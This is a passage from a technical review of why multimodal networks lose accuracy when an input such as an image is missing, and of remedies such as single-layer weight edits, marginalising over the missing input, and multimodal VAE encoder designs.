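Even a correlation this strong doesn't show that rotation causes the loss. Any network that learns to use images must end up with different weights from one trained without them, so the angle may only measure how much the network uses images. The gap also includes unavoidable loss, which grows with the usefulness of the image regardless of how the weights change.

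The amount of training could also drive both quantities, since longer training can move weights further and may also strengthen reliance on the image. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples, compared with 8,500 for Hateful Memes and 2,928 for IU-XRay. Even with fewer passes through the data, the SNLI-VE models processed about 17 times as many examples as the Hateful Memes models and 48 times as many as the IU-XRay models. SNLI-VE also had the largest average gap, at 9.1 points compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for the other two, so the correlation may partly reflect the difference between one large dataset and two small ones.

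### Where cases go wrong

Sui and colleagues also tracked individual cases through the layers. At each layer, they computed the average features of each class, then measured how far each test case without its image lay towards the wrong class, a quantity they call *harm*. They compared harm in the cases the network got wrong with harm in those it got right, and concluded that the difference appears where the modalities interact and often persists to the classifier.

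Their layer-by-layer figures for SNLI-VE are less clear-cut. In the cross-attention network, the difference in harm was already 0.46 in the text features before they were combined with any image features, then 0.37 to 0.41 in the attention layers and 0.44 at the classifier. Cases that would go wrong therefore had misleading text features before fusion. Some were presumably sentences that are hard to judge without the picture, which a text-only model would also get wrong, but the figures don't include a text-only model for comparison.

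The angles alone also don't show where the harm arises. In the concatenation and gated networks, the layer that processes image features was rotated the most, but it showed no harm when the image was missing, because its input was then the same for every case.

### Editing one layer

Sui and colleagues then tried to undo the rotation with a method they call *Geodesic Unlearning*, which changes one layer of a finished network:

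1. Train a text-only model with the same architecture.
2. Score each candidate layer by its angle and its harm, and choose the layer with the highest total.
3. Split that layer's weights into a part built on its top eight directions and a remainder, R.
4. Rotate the eight input directions three-quarters of the way towards those of the text-only model, along the shortest path (a *geodesic*).
5. Put the layer back together and leave the rest of the network alone.

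The new weights are W′ = R + UΣV(0.75)ᵀ, where V(0.75) holds the rotated input directions, and U and Σ are the layer's original output directions and strengths.

On SNLI-VE, the edit raised the cross-attention network's score without the image from 66.35 to 74.41 and lowered its score with both inputs by only 0.11. On Hateful Memes, the network gained 3.25 points without the image but lost 1.27 with both inputs. The edit did not help BLIP-2. Across all nine architectures on SNLI-VE, the average gain was 2.0 points, compared with an average shortfall of 6.9 points relative to the text-only models.

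For the cross-attention network, training the text-only model took 31 minutes and the edit then took about five. Retraining the network from scratch on cases with and without images took 43 minutes in total. Retraining raised the score without the image by 13.57 points, compared with 8.06 for the edit, but lowered the score with both inputs by 0.94 points.

A simpler alternative is to keep the text-only model alongside the fusion network and switch to it whenever the image is missing. The edit already requires this text-only model, which scored 81.85, well above the edited network. The edit is mainly useful if there is room for only one network.

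Because the edit changes the weights directly, it also tests causation, but its results fit the geometric explanation poorly. As a control, Sui and colleagues moved the same eight directions towards the same target along a straight line instead of a geodesic, and the score reached only 66.84. At the three-quarter point, the two paths differ by about 0.02° for an angle of 16°, and by only about 4° even for perpendicular directions. The two edits should therefore have produced almost identical weights, so the geometry can't easily explain a difference of more than seven points.

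A more conventional test gives firmer evidence about the layer. Fine-tuning a small add-on to it, using text without images, raised the text-only score on SNLI-VE by 6.02 points but lowered the score with both inputs by 1.62 points. Changing this layer can therefore recover a good part of the loss, whether or not rotation correctly describes what went wrong.

### Competition during training

The loss may also arise in the encoders. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, studied a simple fusion network that gives each modality a one-layer encoder and adds the encoders' outputs. They proved that when gradient descent trains the encoders together, the network tends to learn each class from only some of the modalities. An encoder trained alone on the same data learns its modality well.

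The update to a neuron for the correct class shows why. For modality r it is proportional to

$$(1-p)\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_r,x_r\rangle\big)\,x_r .$$

Here p is the network's current probability for the correct answer, w_r is the neuron's weights, x_r is the input, and σ′ is the slope of the neuron's response. In this model, for small responses, the slope grows at least as fast as the square of the response. If one encoder's random starting weights respond twice as strongly to a class as the other's, its first updates are at least four times as large. It soon learns the class, p approaches 1, and the factor 1 − p shrinks the updates to *both* encoders, leaving the slower one almost nothing to learn from.

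In this proof, the random starting weights determine which modality dominates. *MOSAIC* (2026) summarises a related account, *greedy learning*, in which the network fits the easiest modality first and leaves the others under-trained.

Huang and colleagues also tested real networks that classified items from text and images. They froze the jointly trained encoders and trained a new classifier on each one's features. Both classifiers did worse than those built on separately trained encoders, and for some classes, such as "fabric", the accuracy of the image classifier fell to zero. An under-trained text encoder would explain why a multimodal model given only text does worse than a text-only model.

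The cross-attention networks of Sui and colleagues fell below the single-modality baseline on all three tasks, whichever input was missing. The dominance of one modality does not fully explain this, because a network that relied on one modality should do about as well as a single-modality model when only that modality remains. *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (2025) offers a reason: the fusion layers shrink the training signal that reaches every encoder, so even the dominant modality ends up performing worse than it would if trained alone.

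### When modalities share neurons

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) traces the neglect of a modality to the fusion layers, where individual neurons often respond to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron might carry a useful signal from a patient's lab results along with noise from the clinical notes. The network can't suppress the noise without losing the lab signal. The noise cancels out whatever the notes could have contributed, and the network comes to rely on the lab results. It then performs almost as well without the notes but fails almost completely without the lab results.

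They argue that training promotes this sharing because gradient descent is biased towards solutions that use few independent directions. They also derive a lower bound on the proportion of shared neurons that combine features from different modalities, and say it grows quadratically with the number of modalities. But if every encoder has the same output size, the bound for m modalities reduces to 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two modalities and 0.8 for five, and grows more slowly as modalities are added.

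The main experiments used MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records, to predict death within 90 days of discharge and readmission within 15 days. They compared two versions of the encoder for the neglected modality: one trained only through the fusion layers, and one that also had its own training objective. The first had a higher loss, and the gap grew with the number of modalities. In a variant with a contrastive objective, the first encoder's loss was 27.7 with two modalities and 167.3 with five, while the second's was 8.0 and 9.6. Competition between encoders would also produce this pattern, so the result doesn't show that shared neurons are the cause.

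A more specific test increased the weight on the neglected modality. As a result, the number of independent directions in the combined representation fell below the number in a single-modality model, as the theory predicts if the network has to reuse shared neurons. Two remedies meant to separate the features reduced or prevented this fall and also improved predictions.

The same paper gives one of the clearest demonstrations that some of the loss is avoidable. Its network predicted death from four types of hospital data. When various combinations of these were missing, filling the gaps with zeros gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.511, barely better than chance, and filling them with training-set averages gave 0.531. Models trained only on the remaining inputs averaged 0.784, so those inputs still held much predictive information that the network failed to use.

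### Encoders or fusion layers?

The one-layer interventions help to distinguish the two accounts. On SNLI-VE, the cross-attention network scored 15.50 points below the text-only model. Editing one layer recovered 8.06 of those points without changing the text encoder, so at least half of the shortfall must have arisen after the encoder. In BLIP-2, by contrast, neither one-layer change recovered more than 0.3 points of the 6.87-point shortfall, while retraining recovered 4.41. The fault in BLIP-2 may be spread over many layers or lie in a part that the edit didn't reach.

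Unequal training is probably not the main cause, because balancing it didn't help when Sui and colleagues tried it in nine settings. They used OGM-GE, a well-known method that slows learning in whichever modality is ahead. The score without the image fell in every setting, by an average of 4.6 points. The score with both inputs fell by the same amount on average, so the networks got worse overall and the average gap between the two scores didn't change. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) makes the related criticism that balancing methods improve under-trained encoders but don't correct how heavily the finished model depends on each modality.

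Much of the evidence on balancing is also weak. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) reimplemented 19 multimodal methods and compared them with a simple fusion network on nine datasets. None of the gradient-balancing methods had more than a 23% probability of beating the simple network by over 1%. One method's published advantage disappeared once they corrected its evaluation, which had chosen the best model using the test set and included recordings of the same people in both training and test data. These results remove one of the main reasons to believe that the imbalance these methods target causes the loss in fusion networks, though they don't refute it.

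Rheude and colleagues also tested how often joint training does worse than the best single modality when no input is missing. Their simple network had a 53% probability of beating the best single modality by more than 1%, and a 41% probability of trailing it by more than 1%. The shortfalls that Huang and colleagues set out to explain therefore occur on some datasets, but far from all.

Both faults probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the architecture. The most direct test is to freeze the text encoder of a multimodal model, train a new classifier on its features alone, and compare the result with a text-only model. Huang and colleagues did this for their networks and found that the encoders were worse than those trained on a single modality. Sui and colleagues report no equivalent test, so the share of the loss that arises in their encoders is unknown.

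### When multimodal training helps the remaining input

Training on several modalities can also improve performance when only one is available. In *MultiLoReFT*, Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler (2026) froze pretrained encoders and learned small adjustments to each modality's features. The training objective rewarded features that also carried information about the other modality. On three datasets (one simulated, one for emotion recognition and one for humour detection), the adjusted features of either modality alone gave more accurate predictions than the original features.

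Their design avoids two of the suspected causes, because joint training can't damage a frozen encoder and each modality keeps its own representation. The comparison is also less demanding than the one in Sui and colleagues, whose text-only models were trained on the task itself. *Lluna* (2026) also starts from pretrained single-modality models and reports that combining them helps on average across eight datasets, even with minimal inputs.

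*Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities* (2025) comes closer to a direct counterexample. Its general model, trained on text, audio and video, matched or beat specialised models when some of those inputs were missing. However, it was trained on all the datasets together, while each specialised model was trained on only one, so the extra data may explain the result.

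## Can the missing input be averaged out at prediction time?

A network trained on complete cases treats a placeholder as a real input, so any single value in the empty slot can mislead it. *Marginalisation* avoids this without retraining by running the network many times with different plausible values in the slot and averaging the answers, giving more probable values more weight. If the network is accurate on complete cases and the values come from the right distribution, the average is exactly right. The main difficulty is getting that distribution.

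### The formula

Ahmad and Tresp (1992), in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*, applied the idea to neural networks at a time when most people simply filled gaps with zero or the average. Let y be the quantity to predict, and split the inputs into an observed part and a missing part. Then

$$p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}})=\int p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}})\;p(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}})\;dx_{\text{mis}}.$$

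The first factor is the network's ordinary output for a complete case. The second is the probability of each possible value of the missing input, given the inputs that remain. The formula follows exactly from the rules of probability, but in this form it assumes that the data are missing at random. If the input's absence is itself evidence, both factors should also depend on the fact that it is missing.

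They illustrate this with six classes that occupy different regions of a plane. A case's vertical position is known but its horizontal position is missing, and the line at that height crosses classes 1, 2 and 3. If nothing else is known about the horizontal position, the correct probabilities are one third for each of those classes and zero for the others. The average horizontal position falls in class 2, so a network given the average assigns nearly 100% to class 2. Any other value gives nearly 100% for whichever class contains it, so no single substitute produces the correct probabilities.

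In a variant of the example, most cases at that height lie in class 1, so class 1 should get the highest probability. An average that weighted every horizontal position equally would not reflect this.

### Recognising hand gestures

Ahmad and Tresp tested the method on seven hand gestures, such as "thumbs up" and "pointing". A computer model of a hand generated 624 training poses for each gesture. The input was ten numbers giving the positions of the five fingertips relative to the centre of the hand. They deleted inputs at random and counted an answer as correct if the true gesture was among the classifier's top two. By this measure, random guessing would be correct 29% of the time.

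On complete data, the best of their three classifiers was an ordinary network trained by backpropagation, which classified 93.3% of test cases correctly. The worst, at 91.4%, was a network of 2,000 bell-shaped (Gaussian) units, which a clustering procedure had placed where training cases were common. But the Gaussian network performed best when inputs were missing. With half the inputs missing, the true gesture was still among its two top-ranked answers about 90% of the time.

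Its advantage was that its units also describe where the data lie. If b_j is the response of unit j and w_ij is its weight for class i, the integral reduces to

$$p(C_i\mid x_{\text{obs}})\approx\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(x_{\text{obs}})}{\sum_j b_j(x_{\text{obs}})},$$

where each unit responds only to the observed inputs. The missing dimensions drop out because a bell curve integrates to one along each of them.

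The backpropagation network contains no such description of the data, so Ahmad and Tresp averaged its outputs over the full range of each missing input with equal weights. It performed poorly. Filling the gaps with average values was also inadequate. On this task, a good result required averaging with weights based on the data.

The Gaussian network differed from the others in more than its description of the data, so the comparison isn't clean. Tresp, Neuneier and Ahmad (1994), in *Efficient Methods for Dealing with Missing Data in Supervised Learning*, ran a better test by supplying an ordinary network with the weights it lacked. For each training case k, they copied that case's values into the empty slots, ran the network (NN), and weighted its output by how closely case k matched the new case on the observed inputs:

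$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_k \mathrm{NN}(x_{\text{obs}},x^{k}_{\text{mis}})\,G_k}{\sum_k G_k},\qquad G_k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\text{obs}}-x^{k}_{\text{obs}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With five of the ten inputs missing, the ordinary network using only the ten nearest training cases had the true gesture in its top two more than 90% of the time, slightly more often than the Gaussian network. When average values replaced the missing inputs, the figure was less than 60%. But a top-two score is lenient, and it doesn't show whether the probabilities were well calibrated.

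Copying values from real cases also reduced the amount of computation. In *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data*, Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier (1993) had extended the weighted integral to training on incomplete records, but for ordinary networks they had to compute it numerically, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of missing inputs. With ten trial values per input, five missing inputs would take 100,000 forward passes. Copying values from ten neighbours takes ten passes, however many inputs are missing.

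### Completing the Gaussian example

Averaging fully repairs the joint encoder in the earlier one-variable example, where the image x measures z much more precisely than the text w does.

Given the text alone, z has mean w/2 and variance 1/2. The image adds noise of variance 0.01, so p(x | w) is a normal distribution with mean w/2 and variance 0.51. For each x, the encoder returns a mean of (100x + w)/102 and a variance of 1/102. Averaging its answers over x gives

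$$\text{mean}=\frac{100\cdot\frac{w}{2}+w}{102}=\frac{w}{2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{102}+\left(\frac{100}{102}\right)^{2}\times 0.51=\frac12 .$$

Both are exactly right. About 98% of the variance comes from differences between passes, and only 2% from the uncertainty each pass outputs. A single pass leaves out those differences, so its prediction is too narrow.

The table compares four ways of filling the missing input's slot when w = 2. The last column shows how much higher each method's average log loss is than the correct posterior's.

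| What goes in the image's slot | Answer | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.02 ± 0.10 | 72 |
| The best single guess, x = 1 | 1 ± 0.10 | 23 |
| Many draws of x that ignore the text | 0.02 ± 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Many draws of x given the text | 1 ± 0.71 | 0 |

Filling in the missing input with the best single guess centers the predicted distribution correctly but makes it seven times too narrow, a general weakness of reconstructing only one value. Sampling the missing input without using the text gives almost exactly the prior. This discards the information in the text, but it is far less harmful than false confidence.

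It's important to average the probabilities themselves, because averaging their logarithms would reintroduce the conditioning gap.

### The Monte Carlo algorithm

Few real networks allow an exact integral, so in practice people approximate it with random draws:

1. Draw a value for the missing input from p(x_mis | x_obs).
2. Put it in the empty slot and run the network once.
3. Keep the output probabilities, or draw a few samples of z from the posterior that the network returns.
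4. Repeat K times and pool the results with equal weight.

Equal weights are correct here because more probable values already turn up more often among the draws.

The algorithm takes K forward passes instead of one, plus the computation needed to obtain the draws. The random error is proportional to 1/√K. In the Gaussian example, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.07 with 100 draws and 0.02 with 1,000. The passes don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. Pseudo-Gibbs sampling must run its rounds in order, but it obtains its images from the model itself, whereas this algorithm needs a separate source of draws.

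### Neural posterior estimation

Much of the recent evidence on marginalisation comes from scientific simulators. An epidemic simulator, for example, turns a transmission rate and a recovery rate into a series of case counts. Researchers want to work backwards from the counts to the rates, but often there is no usable formula for the probability of the data. *Neural posterior estimation* gets around this with a network trained on simulations. Researchers draw parameters θ from a prior, simulate data x, and train the network q to minimise

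$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(\theta_i\mid x_i).$$

The trained network then returns a posterior for new data in one pass, so this is amortised inference with θ in place of z. The networks usually need fixed-size inputs, so they are poorly suited to missing data, as Rosso and Mayo (2025) note in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*. Simulators are useful for studying this problem because researchers can hide any part of the simulated data and still know the true values.

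In *Missing data in amortized simulation-based neural posterior estimation*, Wang, Hasenauer and Schälte (2024) put random gaps in the training simulations instead of averaging at prediction time. They compared three ways of marking the gaps: a constant fill-in value, a constant plus a mask of ones and zeros that shows which values are real, and a list of the remaining values with time labels.

The version with the mask was the most robust of the three. When missing values were filled in with 0.5 and no mask was used, the network treated a real measurement of 0.501 as missing. Adding the mask, which gives the network information that an ordinary joint encoder lacks, let it handle both cases correctly. In another test, the only value left carried no information about the parameters, and all three versions correctly returned the prior, unlike the joint VAEs. In an epidemic model with up to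 15 of 21 time points missing, the version with the mask still came close to the true posterior.

Wang, Hasenauer and Schälte argue that imputation has no advantage in principle, because averaging over imputed values that follow the right distribution gives the same posterior as using only the available data. A network trained on data with gaps learns to output that average directly, as in the gravitational-wave model that Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*.

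### The dispute over zeros and masks

Verma, Bharti and Garg (2025), in *Robust Simulation-Based Inference under Missing Data via Neural Processes*, found that replacing missing values with zeros and adding a mask to mark them can bias the posterior. They tested this method, from Wang, Hasenauer and Schälte, on the Ricker model, a two-parameter simulator of population size over time. As they removed more of the data, the posterior moved further from the true parameters.

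They also proved that averaging with the wrong distribution generally gives the wrong answer. Let p be the true distribution of the missing values given the observed ones, and let p̂ be the estimate used in its place. The error in the posterior mean is

$$\int \mathbb{E}[\theta\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}}]\,\big(p(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}})-\hat p(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}})\big)\,dx_{\text{mis}}.$$

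The error is zero if the two distributions are the same and usually nonzero if they differ, although errors can cancel. When the missing input is informative, nearly all of the mistake in the imputed values reaches the answer. In the Gaussian example, imputed images that are too high by 1 on average raise the answer by 0.98.

This result covers only the mean of the posterior. An imputation model can be unbiased in this sense and still produce severe overconfidence, as the best single guess in the table does. The proof also assumes that the network processes imputed values as real data, so it does not apply to a network that has learned to use a mask to ignore them.

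Their own method, RISE, trains an imputation network and an inference network together:

1. Draw parameters from the prior and simulate a complete dataset.
2. Hide part of it, either at random or with a probability that depends on the hidden values.
3. Train the imputation network to give high probability to the hidden values, and the inference network to give high probability to the true parameters.

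At prediction time, the imputation network generates several possible versions of the missing data. The inference network returns a posterior for each, and the average of these posteriors approximates the marginalisation integral. Because the gaps in the training data can depend on the values they hide, RISE can also learn from data that are missing not at random.

Verma and colleagues tested RISE on four simulators with three levels of missing data and two missingness mechanisms, for 24 settings. They measured the log-probability that each method assigned to the true parameters, where higher is better. RISE scored highest in 22 settings and beat zeros plus a mask by a modest 0.37 nats on average.

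They also trained a classifier to distinguish each method's posterior samples from those of a reference posterior. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can. RISE had the best score in all 24 settings, with scores from 0.80 to 0.97. These scores are a poor guide to how close RISE comes to the right answer, because the reference is the posterior given complete data, which even a perfect method should not match when an input is missing. In the Gaussian example, the correct answer without the image would score at least 0.87.

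Training the two networks together seems to make little difference. With 10% of the data missing, average errors on two simulators were 0.65 and 0.41 for joint training and 0.67 and 0.43 for separate training. These differences are within the reported variation between runs. Small differences are expected because the two terms of the training objective share no weights when the true hidden values are available, as they were in these experiments.

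The amount of training data probably explains much of the disagreement about masks. Verma and colleagues gave each method 1,000 simulations, while Wang, Hasenauer and Schälte generated fresh simulations throughout training, at least 19 million per network. The proof that Catoire and colleagues cite to support placeholders also requires a lot of data. So the bias is a risk when simulations take a lot of computation, but it doesn't show that masks fail in general.

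### Missing colour bands in astronomy

Astronomers now use marginalisation on a large scale. They estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its brightness in several colour bands, but different surveys cover different bands. Gaps can also arise within one instrument. Each filter on the James Webb Space Telescope's near-infrared camera has two slightly different response curves, depending on which half of the camera recorded the object. If a network treats these as separate bands, almost every object lacks measurements in some of them.

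*SBI++* (Wang, Leja and colleagues, 2023) averaged over the missing bands with a network trained on about two million simulated galaxies. For each observed galaxy, it searched the training set for galaxies with similar brightness in the observed bands. It then drew values for the missing bands from these neighbours, ran the network on each draw, and pooled the posteriors. This is close to the method Tresp, Neuneier and Ahmad used in 1994.

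In a test on simulated galaxies with one random band hidden, averaging over the missing band got 34% of redshift estimates badly wrong, compared with 43% for nested sampling, a slower method that performs inference afresh for each galaxy. Averaging probably did better because nested sampling sometimes settled on the wrong one of several possible solutions.

Averaging handles very noisy bands as well as missing ones, because a missing band is the limiting case of a very noisy one. In a related test, the noise in one band was far beyond the training range. A single pass without averaging gave badly wrong redshifts for 69% of galaxies, and some of those answers were very confident. Averaging reduced the share of badly wrong redshifts to 36%, compared with 42% for nested sampling.

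Averaging increased the time per galaxy from about one second to one minute, still roughly 500 times faster than traditional methods. *Extragalactic Multi-Band Exploration of Red Supergiants (EMBERS)* (2026) applied the method to about 1.5 million stars in 15 galaxies, with 50 draws for each star that had missing or unusually noisy bands. Inference succeeded for 98.4% of the stars. The project still needed a separate network for each galaxy dataset because the filter sets differed. *Reimagining SED Fitting with Cosmological Galaxy Simulations and Machine Learning* (2026) likewise fills missing bands with close matches from its training set.

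In EMBERS, some values are missing because the telescope never observed the star in that filter, and others because the star was too faint to detect. Values of the second kind are not missing at random, because their absence is evidence that the star is faint in that band. The method fills both kinds of gap using neighbours that match in the observed bands, and those neighbours could include stars bright enough to be detected in the missing band. Verma and colleagues criticise this family of methods for ignoring why data are missing.

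The training set also affects the answer twice, because it is used both to train the network and to supply the values drawn for the missing input. In an earlier workshop paper on the method, *Monte Carlo Techniques for Addressing Large Errors and Missing Data in Simulation-based Inference*, Wang, Leja and colleagues (2022) found that the averaged posterior sometimes favoured one of two plausible solutions because the training set contained few examples of the other.

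### When the missing input is an image

All these tests kept some data of the same kind as the missing values, whether fingertips, time points or colour bands. The remaining data are usually closely related to the missing values, so similar training cases can supply good draws. Wang, Leja and colleagues warn that this breaks down when missing bands greatly outnumber observed ones. The neighbours then come from almost the whole training set, and its prior strongly affects the answer. Having only a text when the image is missing is an extreme case of this problem.

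If the text is a simple label, stored images are enough to average out a missing image. The joint VAEs on MNIST could have averaged over random training images of the specified digit, which are samples from p(image | label). But this doesn't work for free text. A training set may have no photograph that matches "a brown terrier asleep on a red sofa", and photographs with vaguely similar captions could give the network wrong information about the details that matter.

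The alternative is to learn p(image | text) with a generative model. A joint VAE can't easily provide this itself, because it would first need to draw z given the text, and it lacks that posterior. The images would have to come from a separate text-to-image generator, which may need many passes to produce each one. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026), which also predicts by averaging over missing data, describes the integral as challenging to compute even when no images are involved.

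The generator's errors would also carry over into the answer. Suppose that in the Gaussian example it produced typical images too often, so that its images had the right average but only half the correct spread. The averaged answer would be 1 ± 0.36 instead of the correct 1 ± 0.71. That is too narrow, but still much better than the answer from a zeroed image. Generating the image's features instead of its pixels would take less computation, since the later layers use only the features, but their distribution would have to be just as accurate.

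A developer with enough labelled examples could train a text-only model instead. Averaging over generated images makes more sense if the original network can't be retrained, or if captioned images are plentiful but labelled examples for the task are scarce.

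## Can an encoder be built to accept any subset of inputs?

Averaging over a missing image at prediction time takes many forward passes and a separate source of images. Doing the averaging once, during training, would let a single pass return the right posterior for whatever inputs are present. Researchers have tried two ways of building such an encoder to prevent the collapse seen in joint VAEs. One is to train a separate encoder for each subset of inputs, and the other is to train one encoder per modality and combine their outputs by a fixed rule that leaves out any missing modality.

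### A separate encoder for each subset

JMVAE-kl, the remedy that Suzuki and colleagues proposed, keeps the joint encoder and adds two more, one that receives only the image x and one that receives only the text w. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x,w)-\alpha\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x,w)\,\|\,q_\lambda(z\mid x)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x,w)\,\|\,q_\lambda(z\mid w)\big)\Big].$$

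Here L is the evidence lower bound for the complete pair, φ and λ are the weights of the joint and single-input encoders, and α sets the strength of the two divergence terms, each of which penalises a single-input encoder for differing from the joint encoder on the same case. If the image is missing at prediction time, the model uses the text encoder alone, so the image doesn't need a placeholder.

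At first sight this objective looks wrong. The joint posterior is narrow because the image almost determines z, whereas a text encoder should return something broad. Pulling it towards a narrow target seems likely to recreate the overconfidence. Vedantam, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination*, showed why this doesn't happen. During training, the text encoder receives the same word "dog" alongside many different photographs, and it can't match all their posteriors at once. Let q̄(z | w) be the joint encoder's posterior averaged over all the images that accompany the text w. The average penalty then splits into two parts:

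$$\mathbb{E}_{x\mid w}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x,w)\,\|\,q_\lambda(z\mid w)\big)\Big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar q(z\mid w)\,\|\,q_\lambda(z\mid w)\big)+I\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar q(z\mid w)\,\|\,q_\lambda(z\mid w)\big).$$

The term I measures how much information z carries about which of those images it came from. It is never negative, which gives the inequality, and it doesn't depend on the text encoder, so the text encoder can reduce the penalty only by moving towards q̄.

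Marginalisation computes this same average at prediction time. Here, the training pairs serve as draws from p(image | text). In the Gaussian example, with image precision 100 and text precision 1, the best text encoder has mean w/2 and variance 1/2, which is exactly the correct posterior. The remaining penalty, I, is 1.97 nats.

The order of the two distributions inside the divergence matters because swapping them would make the best text encoder the product of posteriors that causes the conditioning gap. For w = 2, it would return 1 ± 0.10 instead of 1 ± 0.71.

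Real encoders fall short of this ideal. A text encoder that outputs a normal distribution can match only the mean and variance of q̄. If the images for one text form two separate clusters in the latent space, the encoder has to cover both clusters and the empty region between them, where the decoder has had no training. Errors in the joint encoder also carry over into the average. Because all the encoders train together, the term I pushes the joint encoder to discard image details that can't be predicted from the text, though a small α limits this effect.

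### How much the extra encoders helped

JMVAE-kl did much better than the joint VAE on MNIST, as it did on CelebA. The score for MNIST images given their labels rose from −977.2 to −422.4, better than either conditional VAE. Scores for labels given images hardly changed. When Suzuki and colleagues plotted the two-dimensional latent codes, those inferred from labels alone were arranged almost the same way as those inferred from both inputs, with no sign of the collapse.

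However, their score penalises an encoder for appropriate uncertainty. It averages log p(x | z) over samples of z, so samples far from the true z lower a broad posterior's score. In the Gaussian example, the correct text posterior scores 24.5 nats worse than the overconfident 1 ± 0.10. This bias works against a broad encoder such as JMVAE-kl, so the gains are probably real, but the score doesn't measure whether its posteriors have the right width.

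JMVAE-h, another model in the same paper, has no extra encoders. It splits z into two layers of random variables, which was meant to make it more robust to a missing input, but it still has to resample the missing image repeatedly. It scored −552.2 on MNIST after 10 rounds of resampling. On CelebA, its faces looked better than the joint VAE's but did not match their attributes closely, and none wore glasses when the attributes specified them.

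### Training the text encoder on text alone

Vedantam and colleagues proposed a different objective, the *triple evidence lower bound* (TELBO). It adds up three bounds: one for complete pairs, one for images alone and one for text alone. The decoders learn only from the complete pairs. With the decoders held fixed, the text encoder then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda(z\mid w)}\big[\log p_\theta(w\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\lambda(z\mid w)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

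The image doesn't appear in this expression, so the encoder isn't trained to guess it. In the Gaussian example, TELBO and JMVAE-kl have the same optimum, 1 ± 0.71.

JMVAE-kl and TELBO differ when the codes of the training images fill only part of the prior. JMVAE-kl keeps the text encoder within regions the decoder was trained on. TELBO pulls the text encoder towards the whole prior, so its samples should be more varied but sometimes land where the decoder produces poor images.

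To test this, Vedantam and colleagues made a version of MNIST in which every image has four attributes: digit, size, orientation and location. They generated images from full or partial descriptions and used a classifier to identify each image's attributes. *Correctness* is the share of specified attributes that match the description. *Coverage* measures how closely the mix of unspecified attributes matches the true mix, so a posterior that is too narrow would lower it.

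| Training objective | Correctness, all four attributes given | Correctness, one attribute given | Coverage, one attribute given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELBO | 82.1% | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| JMVAE-kl | 85.2% | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| BiVCCA | 67.4% | 68.4% | 85.5% |

The expected trade-off appears but is small. With one attribute given, the difference in correctness between TELBO and JMVAE-kl is within the variation across test splits.

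BiVCCA, an earlier method, did much worse. It trains the text encoder to reconstruct an image that the encoder never receives, which causes the conditioning gap. The encoder produces compromise values of z, and the decoder turns them into a blurred average. One of the designs below has the same fault.

Using a separate encoder for every non-empty subset of M inputs requires 2^M − 1 encoders, or 524,287 for nineteen inputs. In *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning*, Wu and Goodman (2018) treated the image and 18 attributes in CelebA as separate modalities. They calculated that separate encoders for every subset would need 3.6 trillion parameters, compared with 10.9 million for their own design.

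### Multiplying single-input encoders

Wu and Goodman's design, the MVAE, follows from the usual assumption that the modalities are independent once z is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(z\mid x,w)\;\propto\;p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(w\mid z)\;\propto\;\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(z\mid w)}{p(z)}.$$

The single-input posteriors therefore determine the joint posterior. The division by p(z) is necessary because each of them already includes the prior, which would otherwise count twice. Dividing one normal distribution by another can give an impossible negative variance, so Wu and Goodman have each encoder output only what its input adds to the prior. They call this output an *expert*, written q̃. The product-of-experts posterior is

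$$q_{\mathrm{PoE}}(z\mid X)\;\propto\;p(z)\prod_{x_i\in X}\tilde q(z\mid x_i),$$

where X contains only the inputs that are present. For normal distributions, this is the same precision-weighted average as in the worked example, and a missing input contributes no term, just as in the exact solution for factor analysis.

In the Gaussian example, the ideal image expert is centred on x with a precision of 100, and the ideal text expert is centred on w with a precision of 1. These experts give the correct posterior for every subset, so two networks can replace three.

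### Averaging single-input encoders

The MMVAE averages the encoders' distributions instead of multiplying them. Its mixture-of-experts posterior for M inputs is

$$q_{\mathrm{MoE}}(z\mid X)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}q(z\mid x_i).$$

Drawing a sample from it amounts to picking one input at random and ignoring the rest. The MoPoE-VAE is a compromise that forms the product for each subset of the available inputs and then averages all the products:

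$$q_{\mathrm{MoPoE}}(z\mid X)=\frac{1}{2^M-1}\sum_{\emptyset\ne A\subseteq X}q_{\mathrm{PoE}}(z\mid A).$$

It needs only M encoders, but the number of products still grows exponentially.

The table gives each design's answer in the Gaussian example for an image reading of 0.5 and a text value of 2, assuming each single-input encoder is perfect.

| Design | Image and text | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
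| Correct posterior | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 1 ± 0.71 |
| Product (MVAE) | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 1 ± 0.71 |
| Mixture (MMVAE) | 0.75 ± 0.56 | 1 ± 0.71 |
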